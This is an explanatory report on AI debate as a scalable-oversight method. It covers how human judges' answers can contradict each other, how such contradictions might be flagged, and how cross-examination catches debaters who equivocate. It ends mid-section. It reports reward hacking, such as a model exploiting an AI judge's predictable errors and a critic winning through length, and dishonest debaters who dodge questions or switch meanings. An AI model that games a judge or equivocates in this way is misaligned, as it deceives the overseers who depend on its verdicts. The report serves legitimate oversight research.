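# Consistency and revision of human judgements in AI debate protocols

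## How a debate depends on the judge's answers

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which one wins. The debaters narrow the problem down to a question small enough for the judge to answer, and that answer settles the debate. The method therefore depends on a small number of human answers, and people do not always answer related questions consistently. A judge may accept a claim in one debate and an incompatible claim in the next, and may later want to withdraw one of those answers.

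Debate belongs to scalable oversight, a field that seeks ways for people to reliably supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the field's leading protocol, though it proposes a rival method. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) illustrate the need for debate with an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science. Among its many choices, the agent may have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysed only the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to catch that by judging the finished work directly.

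### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one debater sees nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

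The proposal rests on the premise that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, lies lose against a strong opponent, and a system that practises the game against a copy of itself should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others. To support it theoretically, they replace the judge with a simple algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, this judge can check only answers that come with a short proof (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, it can settle any question that a computer could answer using a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE), however long the computation took.

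In a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range, Alice states the total and how many of them lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 halvings lead to a single number, and the judge settles the debate by checking whether it is prime.

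The trick relies on Bob being able to tell which half is wrong, but in many arguments he cannot. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes cases in which both debaters know that at least one step of an argument is false but neither knows which, so Bob cannot identify the false step. Newer protocols address this by allowing only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in their parts.

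### From a claim to a leaf question

Suppose Alice defends the claim that a new dosing rule for a drug is safe for patients over 65, and Bob attacks it. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims on which its truth depends: the trial behind the rule found no excess of serious side effects, the trial's participants resemble patients over 65, and frail patients need no separate adjustment. Bob picks the sub-claim he thinks is false. Alice then splits that one, and they continue until they reach a leaf question, one small enough for the judge to answer directly. The protocol of Li and colleagues works this way, and in each run the human judges only the last sub-claim.

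If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes four levels deep, there are 10,000 possible leaf questions, and one debate puts only one of them to the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a related version of the game, where Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one alleged error. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge can decide by reading log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. The first log₂(*s*) bits identify the step Bob is disputing, and the other three are that step's result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the total is about 23 bits. Much of debate's appeal is that it needs so little expensive human time, but this also makes the outcome depend heavily on each answer the judge does give.

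### Verdicts as rewards

The verdict, or final decision, of a debate can serve as the reward in training, the score a learning system receives for how well it has just done. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker AI judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was her share of the votes and Bob's was the remainder, so a six-to-two vote for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

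In a comparison run without Bob, the model learned to exploit the AI judge's predictable errors. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. With Bob in the game, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him. But adding Bob did not remove the judge's weaknesses, and it gave a second player a reason to look for them. In early runs with no word limit on critiques, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques.

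To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This requirement puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant has to argue for answers it might never have given. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the consultant defend its own answer, without questions from the judge. On coding and logic problems, adding a critic still improved the AI judge's labels in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. It made no difference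 in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it.

When the judges are people, their answers are used only during training. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), human raters answer the disputed questions during training, and the debaters learn to predict what those raters would say. Once the system is in use, nobody consults a human, and users trust the output of one debater, Alice, as long as the other, Bob, raises no objection. *AI safety via debate* also suggests training a separate model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that it can decide most of the training debates. If a judge changes their mind a month later, it may therefore be too late, because the original answer has already shaped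 the system.

### The judge as a black box

Theorists need a model of the person who answers, and the usual one is the human oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each question someone puts to it. In the notation of UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, the oracle is a function

H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over those answers. H(x) is therefore a spread of answers with a probability on each, and every asking draws one of them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, state a common further assumption outright: the draws are independent, even when the question is the same.

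In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debaters predict how likely a human is to give a particular answer. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning that leaves out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so one debater, Alice, gives a probability rather than a yes or no, such as a ¾ chance that a human would see a clear flaw. If her opponent, Bob, objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾. With the constants used in the proof, the formula calls for some 20 million answers to the disputed question, even when a shift in the probabilities of the human answers can change the final result by no more than the same amount.

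Nothing in the definition of H ties the judge's answer to one question to the answer to another, so the judge's answers can be inconsistent. In the dosing rule example, one leaf question could ask whether the trial's participants resemble patients over 65. Another could ask whether the trial left out most frail patients, so that its results do not carry over to them. If the judge answers yes to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.8, and the draws are independent, the judge says yes to both with probability 0.72.

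Asking each question a hundred times and taking the majority removes noise, which varies between repetitions, but not systematic error, which recurs in the same direction every time. Here repetition makes a yes to both questions nearly certain, so if the two answers cannot both be correct, a contradiction is nearly certain too. The 2023 proofs do not cover an oracle that is simply wrong about some questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list that case among their open problems.

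### Why contradictions stay out of sight

Each debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues count this as a strength because the path that two strong debaters choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two professionals is evidence about who plays better. They also treat each debate as an independent game, and their rules don't carry answers from one debate into the next.

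The dosing debate can end in opposite verdicts on the same claim, depending on which sub-claim Bob attacks. If he attacks the sub-claim that the trial's participants resemble patients over 65, Alice points to their ages and kidney function, the judge agrees that they do, and Alice wins. If he attacks the sub-claim that frail patients need no separate adjustment, he shows that the trial left out most frail patients, the judge agrees that its results do not carry over to them, and Bob wins. A system in training that defended the claim in both debates would receive opposite rewards for it.

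The two answers conflict only if "resemble" means that the trial's results apply to patients over 65 in general, and only because the rule covers frail patients, who make up a good part of that group. Someone reading either transcript alone would find nothing wrong with it. The frailty question might also never have come up. With 10,000 possible leaf questions, there are about 50 million pairs that could conflict, and a hundred debates put at most 4,950 of those pairs before the judge, roughly one in ten thousand. Li and colleagues propose running the same debate many times, which puts more leaf questions to the judge, but the purpose is to give Bob more chances to catch a lie. Their protocol has no step that compares the answers.

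The verdict on the dosing rule therefore depends on where Bob chose to attack. If Bob has learned the judge's habits, he will attack the rule on frailty every time. That is how debate is meant to work if the judge is right about frailty, but if the judge is wrong, Bob can reliably defeat a true claim. The list of verdicts would look the same in both cases.

### Who is contradicting whom

Debaters can contradict themselves. Alice might describe the participants as mostly over 75 in one branch of the debate and mostly under 70 in another. Researchers have studied this problem since the earliest work on debate. In an experiment in *AI safety via debate*, an honest player and a liar revealed a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit, each trying to convince an image classifier of which digit it was. The honest player won 88.9 percent of games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and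 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer during the game. Cross-examination also guards against such changes, by putting a question to a copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate and checking whether the answers agree. The judge faces no similar constraint and does not have to commit to anything in advance.

In the dosing case, both debaters may have been consistent. The judge gave two answers that contradict each other, and only the judge can say which one to give up.

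If two different judges answer, and one accepts the resemblance while the other accepts the point about frailty, neither has contradicted themselves. They disagree about a medical question, and pressing one of them for a revision would treat an honest difference of opinion as a slip. Experimenters can handle such disagreement in other ways. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three to seven judges who voted or talked the question over. The human oracle makes disagreement hard to distinguish from inconsistency, because the spread in H(x) can come from one person wavering or from many people who are each quite sure. Telling the two cases apart requires storing who gave each answer along with the answer.

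No published protocol appears to cover every step of comparing a judge's answers, flagging the ones that conflict, finding out why they conflict and deciding whether the judge may change one. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI lists how humans should adjudicate sub-claims as an open problem and asks researchers to propose and test options. Theorists have published protocols for cross-examination and proofs about stable arguments, UK AISI has sketched a rule that lets Bob overrule a limited share of the judge's answers, and experimenters have measured how people's answers change after they read a debate. The steps that would connect this work, from the flag to the revised verdict, are inferences made in this report, and nobody has yet tested them as one procedure.

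## Finding and flagging contradictory answers

The closest published method for comparing a judge's answers comes from research on AI systems. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in systems whose answers nobody can verify, such as chess programs that play far better than any human. They compared a program's assessments of a position before and after turning the board around. When there are no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board doesn't change who is winning, so a program that assesses the two boards very differently must be wrong about at least one. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions, the program Leela Chess Zero shifted its assessment by more than a quarter of its full scale.

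The general method is to choose questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, ask each question separately, and check whether the answers fit that relation. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, though the check does not show which. The check can be done without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

This logic does not depend on who is answering, so it should also apply to a human judge in a debate. That is an inference, because Fluri and colleagues tested chess programs and language models, and most of the later work tested AI forecasters and AI judges. In practice, a person may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, whereas a researcher can ask a language model the same question twice without giving it any record of the first time.

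### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is to repeat the question word for word. If the question has one right answer and a judge says yes on Monday and no on Thursday, one of those answers is wrong. If the judge errs at random on 10 percent of yes/no questions, two answers to the same question disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the time.

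Now suppose the judge is wrong on 10 percent of questions because they misunderstand kidney function, and they give the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated. The error rate is the same, but the judge's two answers to a question never disagree. If half of the errors are random and half are systematic, the two answers disagree about 9 percent of the time. A judge with an error rate of 10 percent can therefore have any rate of disagreement from 0 to 18 percent, and a judge who rarely disagrees with themselves may still be wrong often.

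A judge may change an answer simply because they learned something in between, perhaps from another debate. The change is then an improvement, but the earlier answer still needs review.

Repeating a question also provides a baseline for the other checks, because some contradictions between different questions come from noise alone. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and an older model the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the large conflicts they had seen between paraphrases. Noise played a larger part in a newer test. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, which reduced violations by 42 or 53 percent, depending on the rule.

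Paraphrasing a question tests whether the answer depends on the wording. Fluri and colleagues asked whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports would fall below 50 percent by 2035, then asked the same question in other words. If two versions mean the same thing, a judge who answers them differently has made an error. Word-for-word repetition could miss that error, because the judge may answer each wording the same way every time. But a paraphrase may change the meaning. In the dosing example, a judge could reasonably say that the trial's participants "resemble" patients over 65 but deny that they are "representative" of them. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still warned that some might describe different events. With a human judge, it would be sensible to have someone who hasn't seen the answers confirm that both versions mean the same thing.

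The next check is to present the same two arguments in the opposite order. A judge who preferred Alice's argument when it came first should still prefer it when it comes second. For AI judges, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes counting the pairs in which the winner changes when the order is reversed. This count includes changes caused by randomness as well as by a preference for one position, so it needs to be compared with how often verdicts change when the same order is repeated. If 18 percent of verdicts change when the order stays the same and 30 percent change when it is swapped, the order accounts for roughly 12 percentage points.

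A judge who changes the verdict when the statements are swapped may simply have found them nearly equal. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that AI judges' sensitivity to order is concentrated on close pairs, and that people also disagree with each other about such pairs. When a judge has almost no preference, a small influence such as order can decide the verdict. In a debate, the verdict may also change because Bob's statement usually replies to Alice's and may be hard to follow when placed first. The swap isolates the effect of order only if each debater wrote without seeing the other's statement.

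Asking the opposite question can expose some systematic errors that repeating the same question misses. A judge who tends to agree with whatever a question suggests will say yes every time to "Did the trial include enough frail patients?", and will also say yes to "Did the trial include too few frail patients?" The two answers cannot both be right. If the judge gives probabilities instead, the probabilities of yes to the two questions must add up to 100 percent.

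The two questions have to be exact opposites, though, and in ordinary language they often aren't. A judge can consistently answer no to both "Did the trial show that the drug causes falls?" and "Did the trial show that the drug does not cause falls?" The trial may have been too small to show either.

AI systems have become much better at giving probabilities that add up to 100 percent when they should. In 2023, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite were off by more than 20 points in 11 percent of the pairs that Fluri and colleagues tried. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on puzzles that included all the evidence, and their totals were typically off by no more than 2 points. The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues studied had to search for its own evidence about real events, and it still gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100 percent.

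### Logically linked sets

The strongest checks use three or more questions. For example, an experimenter can ask the judge whether A is true, whether B is true, and whether "A and B" is true. Four of the eight possible combinations of yes-or-no answers are contradictory, such as yes to A, yes to B and no to "A and B". A judge who answers by tossing a coin will therefore pass half the time.

How well this check works depends on whether A and B are true. A judge with a random error rate of 10 percent gets at least one of the three answers wrong in 27 percent of triples. If A and B are both true, the check catches 93 percent of those triples, because any single error produces a contradiction. If both are false, it catches only 40 percent, because a mistaken yes to A is consistent with a correct no to the other two questions.

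People are known to fail checks of this kind. Potash cites the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. A linked set of probabilities can also cover options of which exactly one must happen, so the probabilities must add up to 100 percent. It can also cover claims in which each implies the next. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a candidate who wins by at least 5 percent of the vote also wins by at least 1 percent, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first.

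Another linked set compares a direct answer with one assembled from parts. In one of Potash's puzzles, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, is either careful or careless. The newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful, and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must be

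0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A judge who gave those four numbers for the parts and then put the chance of closure at 45 percent would contradict themselves. This check matters for debate because debate also divides a claim into parts. If a judge's direct answer differs from the one implied by their answers to the parts, the verdict can depend on how the debaters divided the claim.

Potash found almost no gap between the two routes when a puzzle was a plain calculation. The gaps were largest when a claim joined several sub-claims and the evidence was expressed in words such as "usually". For a probability near 50%, the average gap in those cases was equivalent to about 15 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

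To find out how much of the gap was noise, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and measured how much the gap varied between them. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that third from the squared average gap. The remainder is inconsistency that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap before this correction. Afterwards, most of GLM's gap had disappeared and what was left could have been zero, while Gemini's remained clearly above zero. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help with GLM but not with Gemini.

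The same analysis should work for a person, but it requires many questions. A puzzle with two possibilities, such as a careful or a careless newspaper, takes five questions, or fifteen if each is asked in three wordings. A person's contradictions also have more possible innocent explanations, which must be ruled out. A judge may round everything to the nearest ten, or may read "how likely is closure if the newspaper is careful?" as "how likely is it that the newspaper is careful and the plant closes?"

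One check of this kind, which researchers used long before AI judges existed, looks for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recounts that Kendall and Smith proposed counting these circles to test how reliable judges were in experiments comparing items two at a time. Near ties are again the main innocent explanation. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a finding that ties cause 85 to 90 percent of these violations in AI judges.

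### What a count of contradictions proves

Suppose an auditor collects 100 triples of answers, with no answer appearing in more than one triple, and finds that 12 of the triples are contradictory. Each contradictory triple contains at least one error, so at least 12 of the 300 answers (4 percent) are wrong.

The number of contradictions doesn't set a maximum error rate. If A and B are both true in the other 88 triples and the judge said no to everything, all 264 answers are wrong but none of those triples is contradictory. All three answers could also be wrong in each of the 12 contradictory triples. For example, if A is true and B is false, a judge who says no to A, yes to B and yes to "A and B" has made three errors. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 100 percent. A later section covers answers that are consistent but wrong.

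The minimum also holds only if the triples have no answers in common. If the same answer about frail patients appears in all 12 contradictory triples, one mistake could explain every contradiction. The safe minimum is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove all the contradictions.

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) finds the same asymmetry between different judges. Two judges who disagree cannot both be entirely correct, but two who agree completely could be entirely right, entirely wrong or anything in between. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every judge, and a program checks whether any set of correct answers would let them all meet it. If none would, at least one judge has fallen short, though the alarm does not identify which. In a test with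 25 comparisons and two graders, one of them GPT-4, any required accuracy above 46 percent would have set off the alarm.

Contradictions can still help to decide which answers to check. In each of the seven models Potash tested, direct answers that conflicted strongly with the model's answers about the parts had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the error of answers that fitted. Some of this follows from arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. For Gemini, the direct answer was mostly the one further off, while for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek it was the answer assembled from the parts. A flag should therefore cover the whole set of answers, not just the one that looks odd.

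Some consistency checks are much better guides to accuracy than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten checks across a range of AI forecasters. On questions from prediction markets, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For the rule that limits the probability of "A or B", the correlation was 0.14, and on questions made from news articles it was negative. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the pattern. It is unknown whether the same checks would be the best guides to people's accuracy.

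### How little one debate leaves to compare

All of these checks need several answers, but a debate may produce only one. The judge reads few bits in the previous section's 23-bit game, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this holds generally. For every question that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the judge must read around 20, however complex the problem.

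The theorem counts the bits of a written computation that a judge reads. Most of those bits only locate the step that Bob disputes, so the judge assesses a single step and gives no second answer that could contradict the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the count would rise if the judge also had to answer questions about human values.

Answers for comparison must therefore come from other debates or from extra questions. Other debates are a poor source because they mostly deal with different matters. Extra questions are more promising because debate gives the judge very little work to begin with. Turning one leaf question into a triple means the judge has to answer two more questions, which triples the work but keeps it manageable. No published debate protocol includes this step.

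### Who proposes the related questions

The debaters are obvious candidates to look for contradictions, since they know the subject and one of them wants the answer overturned. Evidence from AI systems suggests that a deliberate search finds much more than a random one. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to evolve chess positions towards making Leela as inconsistent as possible, and found up to nine times as many severe failures as with random positions, though fewer mild ones. They found a similar pattern in a system that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording the fact that the system weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation, while rewording a random fact changed only predictions that were already close to even.

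However, debaters have a stake in the result. If Bob proposes the questions, he will test the answers that went against him and not the ones that helped him. He may also write questions that seem logically linked but aren't. Debaters' questions can also differ from those that would come up naturally, a problem discussed in a later section.

An auditor with no stake in the verdict, possibly another AI system, avoids the one-sidedness. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the related questions for every forecast: the opposite, a full set of alternatives, and a chain of increasingly general claims. Paleka and colleagues used two safeguards. One model rated how relevant two questions were to each other, to avoid pairings such as the value of SpaceX and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model rejected sets that lacked the intended logical structure. The second safeguard is essential for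 a human judge, because a badly built set produces a contradiction that isn't the judge's fault.

Random sampling finds fewer contradictions per question, but it is the only one of the three methods that shows how common they are. If 12 of 100 randomly drawn triples are contradictory, the rate among the remaining triples is probably similar. If Bob picked the 100 triples instead, 12 contradictions would still mean at least 12 errors among those 300 answers, but they would be little evidence about the other answers.

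*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses random sampling to check a conference schedule that an AI has drawn up. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks which ones to check at random, so the AI cannot steer them away from a conflict. But sampling is slow when faults are rare. If one of 50 requirements fails, an organiser sampling without repeats must check 48 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If five fail, 22 checks are enough for the same chance of finding at least one.

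Random draws can be combined with questions that follow up a suspicion. If half of the checks are random, the organiser keeps at least half of the guaranteed chance of catching a fault in each round, even if the follow-up questions are useless. To check a judge's answers this way, the organiser would reserve a fixed share of the extra questions for random sampling and give the rest to the debaters or an auditor, but nobody has tried this with a human judge.

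### How many checks to run

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a reviewer who accepts a claim only if it passes every check. Each added check catches more false claims. But the AI may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake, so each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, and adding more checks does not always help.

In the paper's illustration, a false claim passes a correctly performed check 20 percent of the time. The reviewer performs the first check correctly with probability 98.5 percent, and this falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. The aim is to accept at most 10 percent of false claims and reject at most 20 percent of true ones. One check is too few, since up to 21 percent of false claims could pass. Two checks bring that below 5 percent. Twelve checks are too many, since up to 22 percent of true claims could be rejected.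 Two to eleven checks meet both targets.

That calculation ignores how much effort each check receives. If the reviewer's total effort is fixed, each added check makes the others less careful. When the model includes this effect, at most four checks met both targets with a small amount of effort, and at most ten did with nine times as much. These figures come from assumed parameters, and no people took part.

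Flagging an answer is milder than rejecting it, because a flag only prompts a second look. But the trade-off remains, since a second look takes time and may lead the judge to abandon a correct answer. The table shows this trade-off for the judge who errs at random on 10 percent of questions. It lists the outcomes for a right and a wrong first answer when an auditor repeats the question, assuming that the errors are independent and the judge doesn't remember earlier answers.

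| Extra askings | Rule for a flag | Wrong first answers flagged | Right first answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it disagrees | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | any disagrees | 99.9% | 27% |
| 3 | at least two disagree | 97% | 3% |
| 5 | any disagrees | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 5 | at least three disagree | 99% | 1% |

When each question is asked one more time, 1,000 answers produce 180 flags, and in half of them the first answer was right. If any disagreement triggers a flag, asking more times catches hardly any more errors and mostly flags correct answers. Requiring a majority solves this problem for random errors, but repetition never flags systematic ones. A limited number of extra questions would probably be better used on different kinds of check than on many repetitions of one.

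### Where to set the threshold

A set of yes/no answers is either contradictory or not, but probabilities can be inconsistent to different degrees, so someone has to decide how large a mismatch to flag. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election forecast of 48 percent in one run and 50 percent in the next is no reason to discard the forecaster. They set their threshold at a mismatch equivalent to giving one candidate a 50 percent chance and the only rival 60 percent, for a total of 110 percent.

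Their measure of a mismatch is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities. If *p* is the stated probability of an event and *q* that of its opposite, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and V is about 0.01, the threshold. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1 in total, but V is nearly 0.06. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where going from 1 percent to 11 percent makes an event eleven times as likely. This strictness is appropriate when a judge has called something almost certain. For a human judge, the threshold should also be higher than how much the same person's answers vary when a question is repeated, or most flags will reflect that variation.

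An early experiment with people shows how much can depend on such choices. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether judges who each saw only one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were either clearly true or clearly false. They supported each claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added opposing quotations. The main analysis covered 49 arguments with 207 steps. At least four people, and 7.5 on average, estimated how likely each step was to be valid. A claim counted as true only if all of its steps passed.

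Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely. To turn them into a decision, Ought had to choose which estimate to use for each step, such as the median or one near the bottom of the range, and the threshold it had to meet. With an estimate near the very bottom and a threshold of 29 percent, the method classified 67 percent of the claims correctly. It got 59 percent right with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, and 55 percent with the median and a threshold of 75 percent. Calling every claim false would have scored 51 percent, since 25 of the 49 claims were false. Ought fitted its best settings after seeing the results, so they might do worse on new arguments.

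Requiring every step of an argument to pass shows again that extra checks can reject true claims. The arguments had about four steps each, and at the middle setting the method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. The variation in this experiment was between people, so it doesn't show how often any one of them would have contradicted themselves. A threshold tuned to a panel may therefore be wrong for a single judge.

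It would also make sense to rank flags by whether the verdict depends on the conflicting answers. If replacing any of those answers would leave the verdict unchanged, the flag can be reviewed later. If the debate ended on one of them, the verdict should wait until the contradiction is resolved, especially when the verdict is about to be used as a training reward. No published protocol ranks flags this way.

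Automatically removing contradictions does not reliably make the answers more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a forecaster's probabilities with the nearest consistent ones, every violation disappeared but the forecasting error fell by only 2.8 percent. Having an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but the error rose by 4 percent. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast did best, reducing the error by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7 percent. This suggests that when a human judge's answers conflict, the flag should include the reasons the judge gave at the time, along with the answers, the exact wording of the questions and the order of the arguments.

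## Checking whether the debaters' wording caused the contradiction

A debater's wording can cause a flagged contradiction even when the judge has made no mistake. If a debater uses one word in two senses, the judge can give answers that are each right but look incompatible when compared.

Suppose Alice supports the dosing rule by claiming that the trial's participants resemble patients over 65, and that if they do, the trial's results apply to those patients. In one debate, Bob attacks the first claim. Alice explains that by "resemble" she means similar in age, and the judge rightly agrees with the claim. In another debate, Bob attacks the second claim. Alice now explains that she means similar in frailty, and the judge rightly agrees that results from equally frail people would apply. In a third debate, the judge accepts that the trial left out most frail patients, so its results do not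 apply to patients over 65 in general.

Those three answers can all be correct if "resemble" has two meanings, but not if it has only one. With two meanings, a judge who revised any of the answers would give up a correct one. The error is in Alice's argument, which works only if both steps hold in the same sense, and no single debate showed the judge both steps.

### How the problem appeared in human debates

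In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Debaters who understood a physics problem well argued before judges who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. A typical question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

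Free-form debates did not achieve that, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore limited each round to one disputed claim and gave each debater 250 characters for the claim and its supporting sub-claims. This exposed a new problem, because hardly anyone can precisely define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters.

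One debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with its trapped air, its displacement does not change. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The debater could switch between these meanings, using ice and air when the opponent challenged the spill and ice alone when the opponent challenged the increase.

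In general, the dishonest debater makes an ambiguous claim X and also claims that X implies Y. On one reading, X is true but does not imply Y, and on the other, X implies Y but is false. Asking the debater which reading they intend is little use after the challenge, because they then know which one is convenient. The judge also can't simply punish vagueness, because the honest debater has so little space that they have to be vague too.

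### Questioning a saved copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination. In the dosing debate it would work as follows:

1. When Alice writes that the participants resemble patients over 65, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment. This is easy with a language model. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper, one can question the same model after removing the debate's messages from its context.
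2. Bob asks the copy whether "resemble" covers frailty or only age. The OpenAI rules limit the question and the answer to 200 characters each, and let Bob repeat the question about ten times. The copy does not know how the debate went on, so it cannot tell which meaning will be convenient.
3. Bob uses the reply to choose his target. If the copy says "only age", he attacks the step from resemblance to results. If it says "frailty too", he attacks the resemblance.
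4. If Alice later gives "resemble" the other meaning, Bob quotes the copy's answer in the transcript, where the judge can compare it with what she says now.
5. The judge penalises the mismatch. The OpenAI rules tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater whom the evidence shows to be misleading should lose.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it costs the judge no time except for the answers that Bob quotes.

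In a small example from the writeup, Alice says there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Her second count is right if "between" includes 5, but then she has counted 5 twice; otherwise the second count is wrong. In the example, the copy excludes 5, so Bob attacks the second count and wins. If it had included 5, he would have attacked the addition.

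Barnes explained to Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, the principle that a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. Barnes had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. That didn't work because nobody can list everything an opponent might ask about. A saved copy of the debater has the same effect without the list, since the debater has to commit only on points the opponent raises.

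Writing down the list may still be practical when it is short. In the debate system from *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), each AI debater's position includes numbered definitions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. No assumption or piece of evidence may be rated stronger than the weakest definition it relies on. An opponent who shows that "resemble" is badly defined would therefore weaken everything that relies on that definition. The paper's experiments varied the debaters' outlooks and the AI judge's values, but did not measure whether written definitions prevent equivocation.

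### Why one settled account has the advantage

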